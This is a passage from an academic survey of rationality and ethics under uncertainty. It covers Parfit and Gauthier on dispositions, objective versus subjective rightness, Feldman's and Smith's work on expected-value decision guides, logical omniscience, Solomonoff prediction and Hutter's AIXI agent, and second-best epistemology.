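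Gauthier originally accepted that the refusal was rational because the man had acquired the disposition in the reasonable belief that it would improve his life. He later added that the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring it did improve his life. In Parfit's revised story, the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. His disposition has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view it is rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die, even though rescuers have arrived. Parfit saw no sense in staying loyal to a disposition because it had once been useful. The weakest version that Gauthier considered, as Parfit read it, requires that having the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting.

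The verdicts that follow are these:

| Act | Self-interest Theory | Gauthier: the disposition was reasonable to acquire | Gauthier, revised: acquiring it has paid | Weakest version: having it pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver once home | irrational | rational | rational | irrational |
| Drinking the toxin | irrational | rational | rational | irrational |
| Refusing the coconut | irrational | rational | irrational | irrational |
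| Refusing it after the disposition has saved one's life | irrational | rational | rational | irrational |
| Harmful acts while drugged against the robber | irrational | rational | rational | rational |

The weakest version gives the sensible answer in the island case, but it no longer supports keeping promises, which Gauthier set out to defend, since a trustworthy man who has reached home would do better to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to break his promise. This version departs from the Self-interest Theory only in the robbery case, where the disposition still protects the family even though the resulting acts do damage.

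Gauthier said that the mad acts in the robbery were useful because they convinced the robber, and were therefore rational on anyone's view. Parfit changed the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but the act is no longer useful, since it protects nobody. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is still rational, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

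The drugged man, however, is not a fair test of McClennen's view, because he isn't following a plan. The hitchhiker who pays can give a reason for paying. It was part of an arrangement that got him out of the desert, and even after paying he is better off than if he had been unable to make that arrangement. The person who drinks the toxin can give the same kind of reason. This reasoning is strong for promises, where Parfit conceded that talk of commitment makes sense. It is much weaker for the threat-ignorer whose disposition once saved his life, though he too is knowingly following a policy that has served him well. A defender of resolute choice therefore has to explain why past benefits give a reason to pay for a ride but not to die rather than give up a coconut.

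The Self-interest Theory also has a drawback. Its clear-headed followers spend the night in the desert and miss the billionaire's million, unless some drug or hypnotist can change them in time. Parfit replies, in effect as Lewis did to the one-boxers, that irrationality can bring rewards and still be irrational. Gauthier counted it in favour of his own theory that rational choosers are less often worse off under it. But he admitted that people can also profit from reasoning badly about evidence, and Parfit pointed out that this does not make the reasoning good.

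### What authority is left

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a wholly self-effacing consequentialism, one that everyone ought to stop believing, would determine nothing about how people think and would cease to be effective. Parfit found this objection puzzling. Such a theory would require people to have the moral beliefs with the best effects, which is a fairly specific requirement. If people adopted those beliefs and then forgot why, the beliefs and the good they did would still result from people having once accepted the theory.

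This works as long as the world stays the same. Parfit himself considered a case in which new technology makes the adopted morality dangerous, so that believing it raises the chance of nuclear war. Nobody would think of revising it, because nobody would remember that they had chosen it for its effects. He therefore thought that consequentialism could be at most partly self-effacing. A few people should continue to believe it and preserve convincing evidence of how the others came by their morality, which they could produce if things went wrong. They would have to keep this secret from the majority.

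Taking this precaution means conceding part of Williams's point. A standard that no one accepts may still be true, and it still determines which beliefs were worth adopting, but no one can use it to correct a mistake. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter does not need the standard its designer used to choose its program, because the designer can use that standard again to choose a new program if the letters change. Once a wholly self-effacing theory has led everyone to stop accepting it, no one is left who could use it to make such a correction.

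## Objective rightness, subjective rightness and usable advice, 1980 to 2018

Parfit's Clare knows which act her theory favours and does something else. More often, people accept a standard and want to meet it but cannot tell which act it requires. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, W. D. Ross and other moral philosophers noticed that in such cases we are drawn to call the same act both right and wrong. In *Subjective Rightness* (2010), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a security guard in a skyscraper hit by a plane. He expects the lifts to fail and sends everyone down the stairs. The lifts keep working, but the stairs take too long, and the building collapses on people who could have got out. His advice was wrong given what happened, but right given what he believed.

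The usual remedy is to separate two senses of "right". Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act objectively right if it is what an agent who knew all the morally relevant facts ought to do, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what he or she has reason to believe. Parfit regarded objective rightness as a moral theory's ideal, but he thought people should aim at subjective rightness when deciding what to do and look to subjective wrongness when assigning blame. Critics had mocked utilitarians for claiming that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. Parfit thought this claim sounds absurd only because people take it as blaming the parents, when it means that the act would have been wrong if they had known its consequences.

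An agent sometimes knows that the subjectively right act is not the objectively right one, so the subjectively right act is not always the agent's best guess at what is objectively right.

### Choosing what is certainly not best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has to choose between three drugs. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, calls her Dr Jill and supplies numbers. Drug B is sure to cure her patient but has uncomfortable side effects. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him without side effects and the other would kill him, and Dr Jill's evidence does not favour either.

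| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| None | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Almost everyone agrees that Dr Jill should prescribe B, which has the highest expected value. But she knows that B is not the best treatment, because in each column one of the other drugs does better. So she cannot be choosing the treatment most likely to be best. If *p* is the probability that one of the others, say A, is the cure, then A's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which is more than B's 75 only when *p* is above 0.875. If *p* were 0.8, A would probably be the best drug, but she should still prescribe B.

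In Parfit's example, rising floodwater has trapped ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have time to close only one of three floodgates. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are 5, 5 and 9, so the rescuers ought to close gate 3, although Parfit points out that this is certain to be objectively wrong. He refers to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), which has a case with the same payoffs of ten, zero and nine, but where the uncertainty is about whether another person will push a button.

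The miners case also raises a puzzle in logic. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to close gate 1, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to close gate 2. The miners are in one shaft or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to close gate 1 or gate 2. But they ought to close gate 3. Some philosophers have responded by restricting *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Anyone who accepts both kinds of rightness can keep the rule, because the two conditionals are true of what is objectively right, while the claim about gate 3 concerns what is subjectively right. The conditionals are false in the subjective sense, since the miners' location does not affect what the rescuers ought to do if the rescuers have no evidence of it.

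### Expected value as a standard and as a guide

Despite these cases, one can still maintain that actual results determine which acts are right. Objectivists hold that moral obligations do not depend on the agent's beliefs or evidence. Spelman observes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics have all traditionally been objectivist. Peter Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021) tentatively defends objectivism against two rivals. Subjectivists think an act's moral status depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence, and those Graham calls ecumenists think it depends on both these and the other facts.

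Graham has to explain why a conscientious doctor would do something she knows to be wrong. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) reports his explanation that some wrongs are more serious than others. Giving the patient the second-best drug is a minor wrong and killing him is a grave one, so a conscientious doctor commits the minor wrong to avoid risking the grave one. Graham thinks that people who say Dr Jill ought to prescribe B are using the "ought" of means and ends. The devil could use the same "ought" to conclude that he ought to cause a plague rather than an earthquake because a plague would cause more suffering.

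Smith objects that Dr Jill ought to prescribe B even if she does not care about acting morally, so the "ought" cannot depend on her goals. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals she ideally ought to have. But there are also financial and athletic ideals, and Smith argues that specifying a moral ideal makes the "ought" moral again. This is a good argument that the advice to Dr Jill is moral, but it does not settle whether prescribing B is wrong. An objectivist could agree that morality includes advice for uncertain people and still hold that those who follow it sometimes act wrongly.

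Michael Zimmerman (2006) denies that Dr Jill acts wrongly. He rejects the views that people ought to maximise actual value and that they ought to do whatever they think will maximise it. He defends a version of the view that they ought to maximise expected value. In his version, as Feldman describes it, both the probabilities and the values depend on the agent's evidence. One multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value that this evidence supports assigning to it, and adds up the results. On this view, Dr Jill ought to prescribe B, and prescribing A would be wrong even if it cured the patient.

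Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies reached a similar verdict in 1992 about a doctor who takes such a gamble and wins, but they started from an objectivist position. They thought that acts have objective chances of leading to various outcomes, whatever anyone believes, and that the ideal is to maximise

OV(a) = Σ Ch(O | a) · V(O)

where Ch(O | a) is the chance of outcome *O* if the agent does *a*, and V(O) is its value. If one puts the agent's degrees of belief in place of the chances, the same formula gives the act's *subjective* value. Since people seldom know the chances, Oddie and Menzies proposed that they average the chances they consider possible, weighted by their confidence in each. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor is equally confident that a drug has a 0.9 chance of curing a patient and that it has a 0.3 chance, and that otherwise it kills him. The average is 0.6, so with values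 of 100 and −100 the drug scores 20. Its objective value is either 80 or −40, and the doctor does not know which.

Expected value is therefore the standard of rightness for Zimmerman, but for Parfit it is how people should choose when they cannot identify the act that meets the standard. Readers cannot tell from the principle's wording which role it has. Smith describes two people, Liz and Ned, who both choose the act with the highest expected utility. Liz believes that the right act is the one with the best results, and she uses expected utility because she does not know which act that is. Ned may believe that having the highest expected utility makes an act right. If both later learn that another act would have turned out better, Liz should conclude that she did the wrong thing for a good reason, and Ned that he did the right thing.

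Accepting the principle does not by itself give Liz or Ned a decision procedure. Feldman points out that a procedure is a series of steps, and a statement of which acts are right contains no steps.

### Feldman's nine steps

Feldman was replying to philosophers who had turned to expected utility because they thought it more practical. Critics of utilitarianism had objected that nobody can tell which act will have the best results. In a 2002 textbook, Mark Timmons suggested that utilitarians could keep actual results as the criterion of rightness and use expected utility to decide, since people can apparently calculate it in many cases.

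Feldman wrote the calculation out in nine steps. A person lists the available acts. For the first act, they list every possible outcome, its value and its probability given the act. They multiply each value by its probability, add the products, and repeat this for the other acts. The last two steps are to identify an act with the highest total and to do it.

Dr Jill cannot complete even the first step. Doctors in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, and the possible doses and combinations give her millions of alternatives. Even if she considered only the most obvious ones, she would have to list their outcomes, and Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go. In one of his examples, the patient takes a painkiller, feels better by morning, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr Jill has no number in mind for the value of that outcome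 and has never considered its probability. Letting her use her own opinions does not help, because she has none about most outcomes. If someone gave her the values and probabilities of a thousand outcomes for a single treatment, Feldman thinks her patient would die before she worked out the total.

Finding the act with the highest expected utility is even harder than finding the act with the best actual results, because an agent has to consider everything each act might lead to, not just what it would in fact lead to. Oddie and Menzies had said that their rule uses only materials accessible to an ordinary mind. Feldman answered that access to the materials isn't enough, since ordinary people can also get a chisel, a hammer and a block of marble but can't carve Michelangelo's *David*.

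Defenders of expected utility often say that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman replies that a defender of actual utility can say the same, so expected utility loses its supposed advantage. But the two kinds of estimate can lead to different choices. A doctor who estimates which drug will have the best results will choose A or C, since she knows that it isn't B, and half the time she will kill the patient. A doctor who estimates expected values will choose B. Feldman argues convincingly that people can rarely calculate expected utility, but it may still be the better quantity to estimate.

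Feldman also considered whether people avoid blame by maximising expected utility. He imagined a drunk doctor who keeps getting his sums wrong and hands over the first bottle in a drawer. By luck, it is the treatment with the highest expected utility, but the doctor is still to blame. Another doctor checks his figures twice but prescribes a different treatment because solar radiation has upset his calculator, and he is not to blame. Feldman concluded that no single method always protects people from blame. Sometimes they should ask an expert or follow conventional morality. If little is at stake and they know almost nothing, they may as well toss a coin. Occasionally, when they have few options, good statistics and plenty of time, they can calculate expected utilities.

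### Smith's ranked guides

Smith (2018), in *Making Morality Work*, includes such a variety of methods within moral theory itself. Her theory has an upper tier, which gives the correct account of right and wrong, and a lower tier of decision guides for people who cannot apply that account directly. Graham (2019), in a review also titled *Making Morality Work*, explains how Smith ranks the guides. The highest has the same content as the account of right and wrong, and is for people who know which act satisfies it. The next is to maximise expected value, with value measured by the moral theory in question. Guides further down require less information, and the lowest permits every act. People may do any act permitted by the highest-ranked guide they can use.

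Smith does not write out the whole ranking, but in her earlier article she suggests that someone who cannot use expected value might use a satisficing rule or *maximin*, choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For example, if a laboratory tells Dr Jill that A is the safe drug, she can use the highest guide and prescribe A. If she thinks A and C equally likely to be safe, she can use expected value and prescribe B. If she knows that either A or C is fatal but has no idea how likely it is to be A, she cannot calculate an expected value, but she can use maximin. The worst outcomes are −100 for A and C, −50 for no treatment and 75 for B, so she again prescribes B. Some guides require almost no understanding of the case, such as Smith's example of doing what one's predecessor in the job did in similar circumstances.

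Whether a person can use a guide depends on what they believe when deciding. Smith gives the case of a doctor named Sue. One drug would partly cure her patient, an outcome worth 100. Another has an 80% chance of curing him completely, worth 1,000, and a 20% chance of killing him, worth −25,000. The second drug's expected value is 800 − 5,000 = −4,200, so the first is much better. Suppose Sue knows the probabilities and values but has not calculated the second drug's expected value. Smith holds that the principle of maximising expected value does not yet make prescribing the first drug subjectively right, because Sue does not yet believe that this drug has the higher expected value. Prescribing it becomes subjectively right under the principle once she has done the calculation. On this view, thinking can change what a person subjectively ought to do without any new evidence. Savage's axioms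 exclude this possibility because they describe someone who has already done the thinking.

Beliefs also determine which acts have a subjective status. In another of Smith's examples, Rachel believes that it would be best to turn her car's ignition key, but she has had a stroke and cannot move her arm. Turning the key is subjectively right even though she cannot do it. If she does not realise that she could do some other act, that act has no subjective status, even if it is objectively right.

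### Who has to be able to use a theory

Smith's theory answers the demand that a moral theory be usable. According to Graham, she finds four reasons people have given for this demand. Some think being usable is part of the concept of morality. Others think it would be unjust if only well-informed people could live a successful moral life. The last two reasons appeal to results: morality is supposed to improve social welfare, or to bring about the best pattern of acts, and an unusable theory would do neither.

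The demand that a theory be usable can be stronger or weaker. Suppose a driver wants to follow the rule of stopping at red traffic lights, and brakes because he mistakes a red beer advertisement for one. He has used the rule to decide, but he has not done what it requires. Smith makes only the weaker demand, that people be able to use a theory to decide, because no plausible theory could ensure that everyone who tries to follow it succeeds. She therefore provides special guides only for people who are uncertain and so cannot reach a decision from the theory alone. People who are mistaken can reach a decision from the theory as it stands, and if it is the wrong decision, their ignorance excuses them.

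Graham doubts that uncertain people need these guides. He imagines knowing only that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50% chance of having no effect. If someone presses the button because he believes that people ought to maximise utility, he has surely used that theory to decide. Smith's definition implies that he has not, because it requires him to believe outright that pressing the button will maximise utility. Graham thinks that a better definition would make the guides unnecessary. But his example is easy, because pressing the button cannot make things worse. Dr Jill has to weigh a somewhat better cure against the risk of killing her patient. She cannot do that using only the belief that the right act is the one with the best results, because it implies only that B is wrong and that either A or C is right.

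Some people would have trouble following even a guide that depends only on their own beliefs. Smith describes a mother, Allison, who believes deep down that her daughter has a learning disability but cannot face it. If asked, she would sincerely say she does not believe it. Given what she really believes, she ought to have her daughter tested, but she thinks her beliefs support refusing the test.

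People can also be unsure how the guides rank. Smith therefore adds precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, counsels for ranking the maxims, and so on endlessly. An uncertain person finds guidance at the first level where they are no longer uncertain. Lipman's levels of procedures are also endless, but they are part of an economist's model of a person, whereas Smith wants hers to help the person who is choosing. She accepts that her levels can't help someone who is uncertain at all of them, but expects such people to be uncommon. Graham suspects they are common, because people tend to be less certain about more abstract questions. A doctor who does not know which drug to give is unlikely to have firm views about how to rank the principles for ranking decision guides.

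Smith also holds that people apply their moral theory through a guide only if they use the guide because they believe it is appropriate to that theory. The regress therefore matters in practice, even though most doctors would prescribe B without thinking about any of this. A doctor who prescribes B out of habit has chosen well without applying her theory. If Smith dropped this condition, more people would count as having guidance, but it would be less clear that their moral theory guided them.

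Zimmerman concedes that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what people ought to do when they do not know what they ought to do. His view therefore needs support other than its usefulness. The drug case provides it, because Dr Jill ought to prescribe B whether or not she could complete Feldman's nine steps.

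## Whether uncomputable standards bind limited agents, 1967 to the present

The expected value that Dr Jill ought to maximise allows for her ignorance of which drug is fatal, but not for ignorance of logic. Its probabilities have to obey the axioms of probability theory, one of which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. Anyone who fully obeyed the axioms would therefore be certain of every truth of logic and equally confident of any two logically equivalent statements, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that once the axioms cover arithmetic, the agent must also be certain of the output of every computation that finishes, including those that would take too long to run. By this standard, an agent offered a bet on the 10^30th digit of π ought already to know the digit.

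In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking objected to the demand that people be certain of every logical truth. He proposed that they need be certain only of those they know to be logical truths. His proposal also limits a standard argument for the axioms of probability, that a bookmaker can sell anyone who violates them a set of bets that are jointly sure to lose. Suppose a particular digit of π is odd, but neither the bookmaker nor the buyer can tell. A buyer who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is even is sure to lose. On Hacking's view, the argument rules out only bets that lose in every case the person considers possible. This standard is closer to how people judge each other, but people who have thought less have fewer requirements to meet. For example, a person can hold two conflicting beliefs without breaking any rule if he has never noticed the conflict.

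### Slow, intractable and uncomputable

A computation can be too slow for an agent to use, as when the mail sorter has 3 seconds to run a 4-second routine, but a faster machine solves that problem.

Other computations are intractable: the time they need grows so quickly with the size of the problem that faster machines hardly help. If each extra variable doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, the kind of reasoning about diseases and symptoms that Horvitz wanted to speed up, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless all such problems are also easy to solve, every exact method will take impractically long on some large networks.

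An uncomputable quantity is one that no program can work out, however much time and memory it has. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Logical omniscience is also uncomputable, because although a program can list the truths of standard logic one after another for ever, no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is one of them. Engineers can hope to get round slowness, and sometimes intractability, but no computer will ever fully meet a standard that requires an uncomputable quantity.

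### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

Two of the most ambitious standards in the theory of artificial intelligence are uncomputable. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting the next item in a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as Bayesian reasoning that starts with every computable hypothesis. Take a universal machine *U*, which can run any program, and write ℓ(p) for the length of a program *p* in binary digits. The prior probability of seeing a string *x* is

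M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x

Each additional digit halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count for more. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string *x* followed by a 1. Suppose only two programs print *x*. One has 10 digits and prints 0 next, and the other has 13 digits and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the predicted probability of 0 is 8/9.

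If a computable process generates the data, even a partly random one, Solomonoff's probabilities converge on the true ones. But computing M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print *x*, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will print it. A machine can produce better and better estimates of M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot compute how close they are. A prediction is the ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can rise and fall.

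In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this predictor with expected-reward maximisation to define an agent called AIXI, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step the agent performs an act *a* and receives a percept *e* that includes a reward *r*. If the present step is *k* and the last is *m*, AIXI chooses

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

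The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce the percepts e_1 to e_m in response to the acts a_1 to a_m. Each program is a hypothesis about the agent's environment. AIXI considers every possible future, adds up the rewards in each, and weights the total by the programs that would produce that future and fit everything so far. It then picks the act that leads to the highest weighted total, assuming it also chooses best at every later step.

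Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run, AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* units of time per step. Each program proposes an act and estimates the reward it will bring. AIXItl keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate, runs them all, and takes the act with the highest estimate. Each step takes time of the order of t · 2^l. If *l* is 100, which is less than 13 characters of text, and each program runs for a millionth of a second, a single step takes about three million times the age of the universe.

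### How much depends on the universal machine

The formulas for M and AIXI both refer to a universal machine *U*, and there are infinitely many to choose from. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For prediction, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, and enough data outweigh a fixed difference in the prior.

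But an agent sees only the data that its own acts produce. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used this to construct universal machines that make AIXI perform badly. One kind gives AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, which puts a large weight on the hypothesis that any departure from a given policy ends all reward for ever. The policy can be any computable one, such as always doing nothing. AIXI then follows it as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not too close to zero. The hypothesis may be false, but AIXI never finds out, because the expected loss from testing it is too great.

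Another of their constructions makes AIXI indifferent. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the details for an agent that chooses between two acts, 0 and 1, and counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps. The machine reads the start of every program as a list of instructions on whether to swap the two acts at each step. The lists are all the same length, so they have equal weight. For every environment where act 0 is rewarded at a given step, there is an equally probable one where act 1 is rewarded instead, so AIXI regards all policies as equally good. The thesis also constructs a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

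Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter showed that, depending on the machine chosen for the measure, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all computable environments and better in some. They concluded that their results undermine all existing optimality results for AIXI.

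*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes adding exploration as a partial remedy. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were real, and then picks again. This agent escapes the dogmatic prior by taking actions that AIXI's formula ranks as mistakes. Following the formula is a poor way to eventually perform well in every computable environment. One could reply, as Hutter suggested, that AIXI is optimal by construction because "optimal" means maximising expected reward, but this makes it optimal only relative to a prior, and the theory doesn't determine which prior to use.

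### An "ought" that nobody can obey

Many critics of such standards rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". The philosopher Declan Smithies believes that rationality does require logical omniscience. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* he sets out the argument against his own view, which in outline is this:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, people ought to be logically omniscient.
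2. If they ought to be, they can be.
3. They cannot be.
4. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

The third step is hard to deny. But people with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, and this belief is irrational even though they cannot give it up. If rationality can require something that a particular person cannot do, it is not obvious why it could not require something that nobody can do. The philosopher David Christensen compared assessing rationality to other kinds of evaluation and remarked that "we need not grade on effort".

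Smithies thinks the argument confuses two senses of "ought". In a thin sense, a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air even if he can't, because that is the standard for juggling. In a thick sense, people ought to do only what others can fairly hold them responsible for. The argument's first step is true only in the thin sense, and its second only in the thick sense. People can then be judged by an uncomputable standard without being obliged to meet it.

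This is a good reply to the argument, but it leaves people with two standards that can differ on which act is right. Christensen imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. Someone offers him a bet in which he wins a nickel if the proof is correct and loses his house if it is not. If the proof is correct, an ideally rational person would be certain of that and take the bet. But Christensen ought to refuse, because he sometimes makes mistakes and would end up homeless if he regularly took such bets. Smithies accepts both verdicts and says the right one depends on whether we take human limitations into account.

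Richard Foley asked why the ideal should include logical omniscience but not knowledge of every empirical fact. People can approach empirical omniscience more or less closely too, yet nobody thinks Dr Jill is irrational because she does not know which drug is fatal. Christensen answered with the example of Kelly, who knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being near a grizzly cub is dangerous, but she does not know that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly is reasoning badly. Christensen argued that removing all mistakes like Kelly's would result in logical omniscience.

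The Kelly example is convincing because the inference Kelly overlooks is short. Lipman's chooser, who cannot tell whether a 500-digit number is prime, has not overlooked anything in that way, and being uncertain seems to be part of reasoning well for that person. Christensen and Smithies have to treat the two cases as differing only in degree.

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr explains how one "ought" could cover both ideal and limited thinkers. What someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which facts we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six. But given that it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. These statements use the same ranking but hold different facts fixed, so they don't conflict. Similarly, people ought never to forget their evidence, but if they have forgotten some,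 their beliefs ought to fit what they remember.

Carr argues that only the top of the ranking is independent of convention. This is a reply to a possible objection that only the lower part matters, since nobody reaches the top and a hiker can compare two nearby mountains without knowing which is the highest in the world. A human mind could manage many different small sets of inference rules, and no fact about truth favours one over another, so communities settle on a set so that their members can trust each other's conclusions. Ordinary standards can therefore be stricter than the ideal. If a mathematician leapt straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, people would call it a lucky guess, even though the leap is valid and an ideal thinker could make it.

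Carr's account makes the ideal a genuine standard for human beings, but it implies that the ideal does not determine what is second best. Someone who knew exactly what an ideal thinker would believe might therefore still not know how a limited thinker should reason.

### Getting closer to the ideal

Julia Staffel tries to close this gap in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). According to a review, *Settling the Unsettled*, her main claims are that rationality comes in degrees and that non-ideal thinkers should try to approximate ideal rationality. Some of the support is mathematical. Suppose Joshua assigns a probability of 0.2 to both "the coin will land heads" and "the coin will not land heads", although the two should add up to 1. A bookmaker can pay him 20 cents for a promise of $1 if the coin lands heads, and another 20 cents for the same promise if it doesn't, so Joshua is sure to lose 60 cents.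 The nearest coherent pair of probabilities is 0.5 and 0.5. As he moves towards it, his guaranteed loss shrinks to zero, and his inaccuracy, measured by the squared distance from the truth, falls from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, adds that Joshua knows the coin is biased and has only a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has to choose between two options:

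| Option | Heads | Not heads | Expected value at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua consults his present probability for heads, he chooses G, which is better. If he first makes himself coherent by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, F looks worth 3.5 and G only 2.5, so he chooses F and loses 0.8 on average. He ought to move towards 0.2 and 0.8 instead, but the nearest-point rule would not tell him to do so. Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs only a small repair, measuring how well beliefs guide action in general instead of how much a bookmaker could extract. Staffel also does not offer her theory as advice about how particular people should revise their beliefs. But the case shows that becoming more coherent can make a person's choices worse. In a related result, Babic found that updating by Bayes' rule can make an incoherent agent less coherent,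 depending on the evidence.

Sometimes an agent could move closer to the ideal only by luck. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that he can only guess which are which. An ideal thinker would give each theorem a probability of 1 and each negation a probability of 0. Smithies ought to give each 0.5, although he would be closer to the ideal if he raised his probabilities for the theorems and lowered them for the negations. He concludes that approximating the ideal has to mean reasoning better, rather than having probabilities closer to the ideal ones.

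Reasoning better in one respect can also lead to worse choices. Suppose an agent overstates both benefits and costs by 20%. Offered a benefit of 100 at a cost of 90, it sees a benefit of 120 and a cost of 108, and correctly accepts. If it stops overstating benefits but still overstates costs, it sees a benefit of 100 and a cost of 108, so it refuses and forgoes a gain of 10. Its two errors had been cancelling each other out.

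The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains it for philosophers. Suppose that a goal F depends on several continuous variables x₁ to x_n, and that a constraint G = 0 limits their joint values. At the optimum, the variables satisfy the conditions

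F′ᵢ / F′ₙ = G′ᵢ / G′ₙ for each i from 1 to n − 1

where F′ᵢ is the rate at which F changes with xᵢ. Now suppose that something prevents the agent from satisfying one of these conditions. It is natural to think that the agent should still satisfy the others. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when the variables interact, the best remaining option generally violates the others too.

Daoust applies the theorem to Staffel's model. Anna has probabilities *a* for A, *b* for B and *c* for not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that their joint chance is 0.5. Her distance from the ideal is

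F(a, b, c) = (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

The agent also has a psychological limitation that ties the three numbers together, but she can still reach a distance of zero, with a = 0.772, b = 0.648 and c = 0.352. Daoust then adds a second limitation that makes one of the optimal conditions impossible to meet. The best the agent can now do is about a = 0.892, b = 0.701 and c = 0.235, at a distance of 0.0198, and these numbers violate the remaining condition as well.

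Daoust specifies the second limitation only by an equation, and it is hard to say what kind of mind would have it. He is also careful about the theorem's scope, noting that the usual Bayesian requirements are all or nothing, and so not continuous variables, and that several philosophers who appeal to the second best describe cases the theorem does not cover. The agent with two faults is not strictly an instance of it either. These cases refute the general rule that an agent who cannot be ideal should acquire as many features of an ideal agent as possible, but they don't refute the ideal as a way of ranking results. The 20% agent's acceptance was correct because it gained 10, which is a gain by the original standard. Bounded optimality avoids the difficulty by scoring a program as a whole, with all its faults together.

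### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's ideal predictor is also partly arbitrary, because its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Its defenders' standard reply is that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. They also standardly answer the objection that nobody can compute the predictions by saying that people can use computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders cannot give both replies, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original predictor.

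The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by making the next digit 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least a half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then never gives the actual next digit a probability above a half. But a program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and applying the rule, so Solomonoff's method eventually predicts it almost perfectly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats this as a fundamental conflict between two computability requirements on a universal predictor, and holds that in this sense no prior is universal.

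A defender could give up one of the answers. Many Bayesians accept that a prior is a personal matter, and they could say the same about the choice of machine. But then Solomonoff's method no longer provides a single standard that all predictors should approximate. Or a defender could keep the uncomputable method as a standard but not as a guide. Neth thinks it would then be useless for guiding science or designing agents. That goes a little too far, since a designer could still learn from it which kinds of regularity a program fails to detect. Still, "approximate Solomonoff" is incomplete advice, because a designer has to decide which sequences the program may fail on, and the ideal, which learns them all, does not help with that decision. The designer cannot avoid the decision by finding a short program that learns nearly all of them, because Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal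 Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

### Standards that a program can meet

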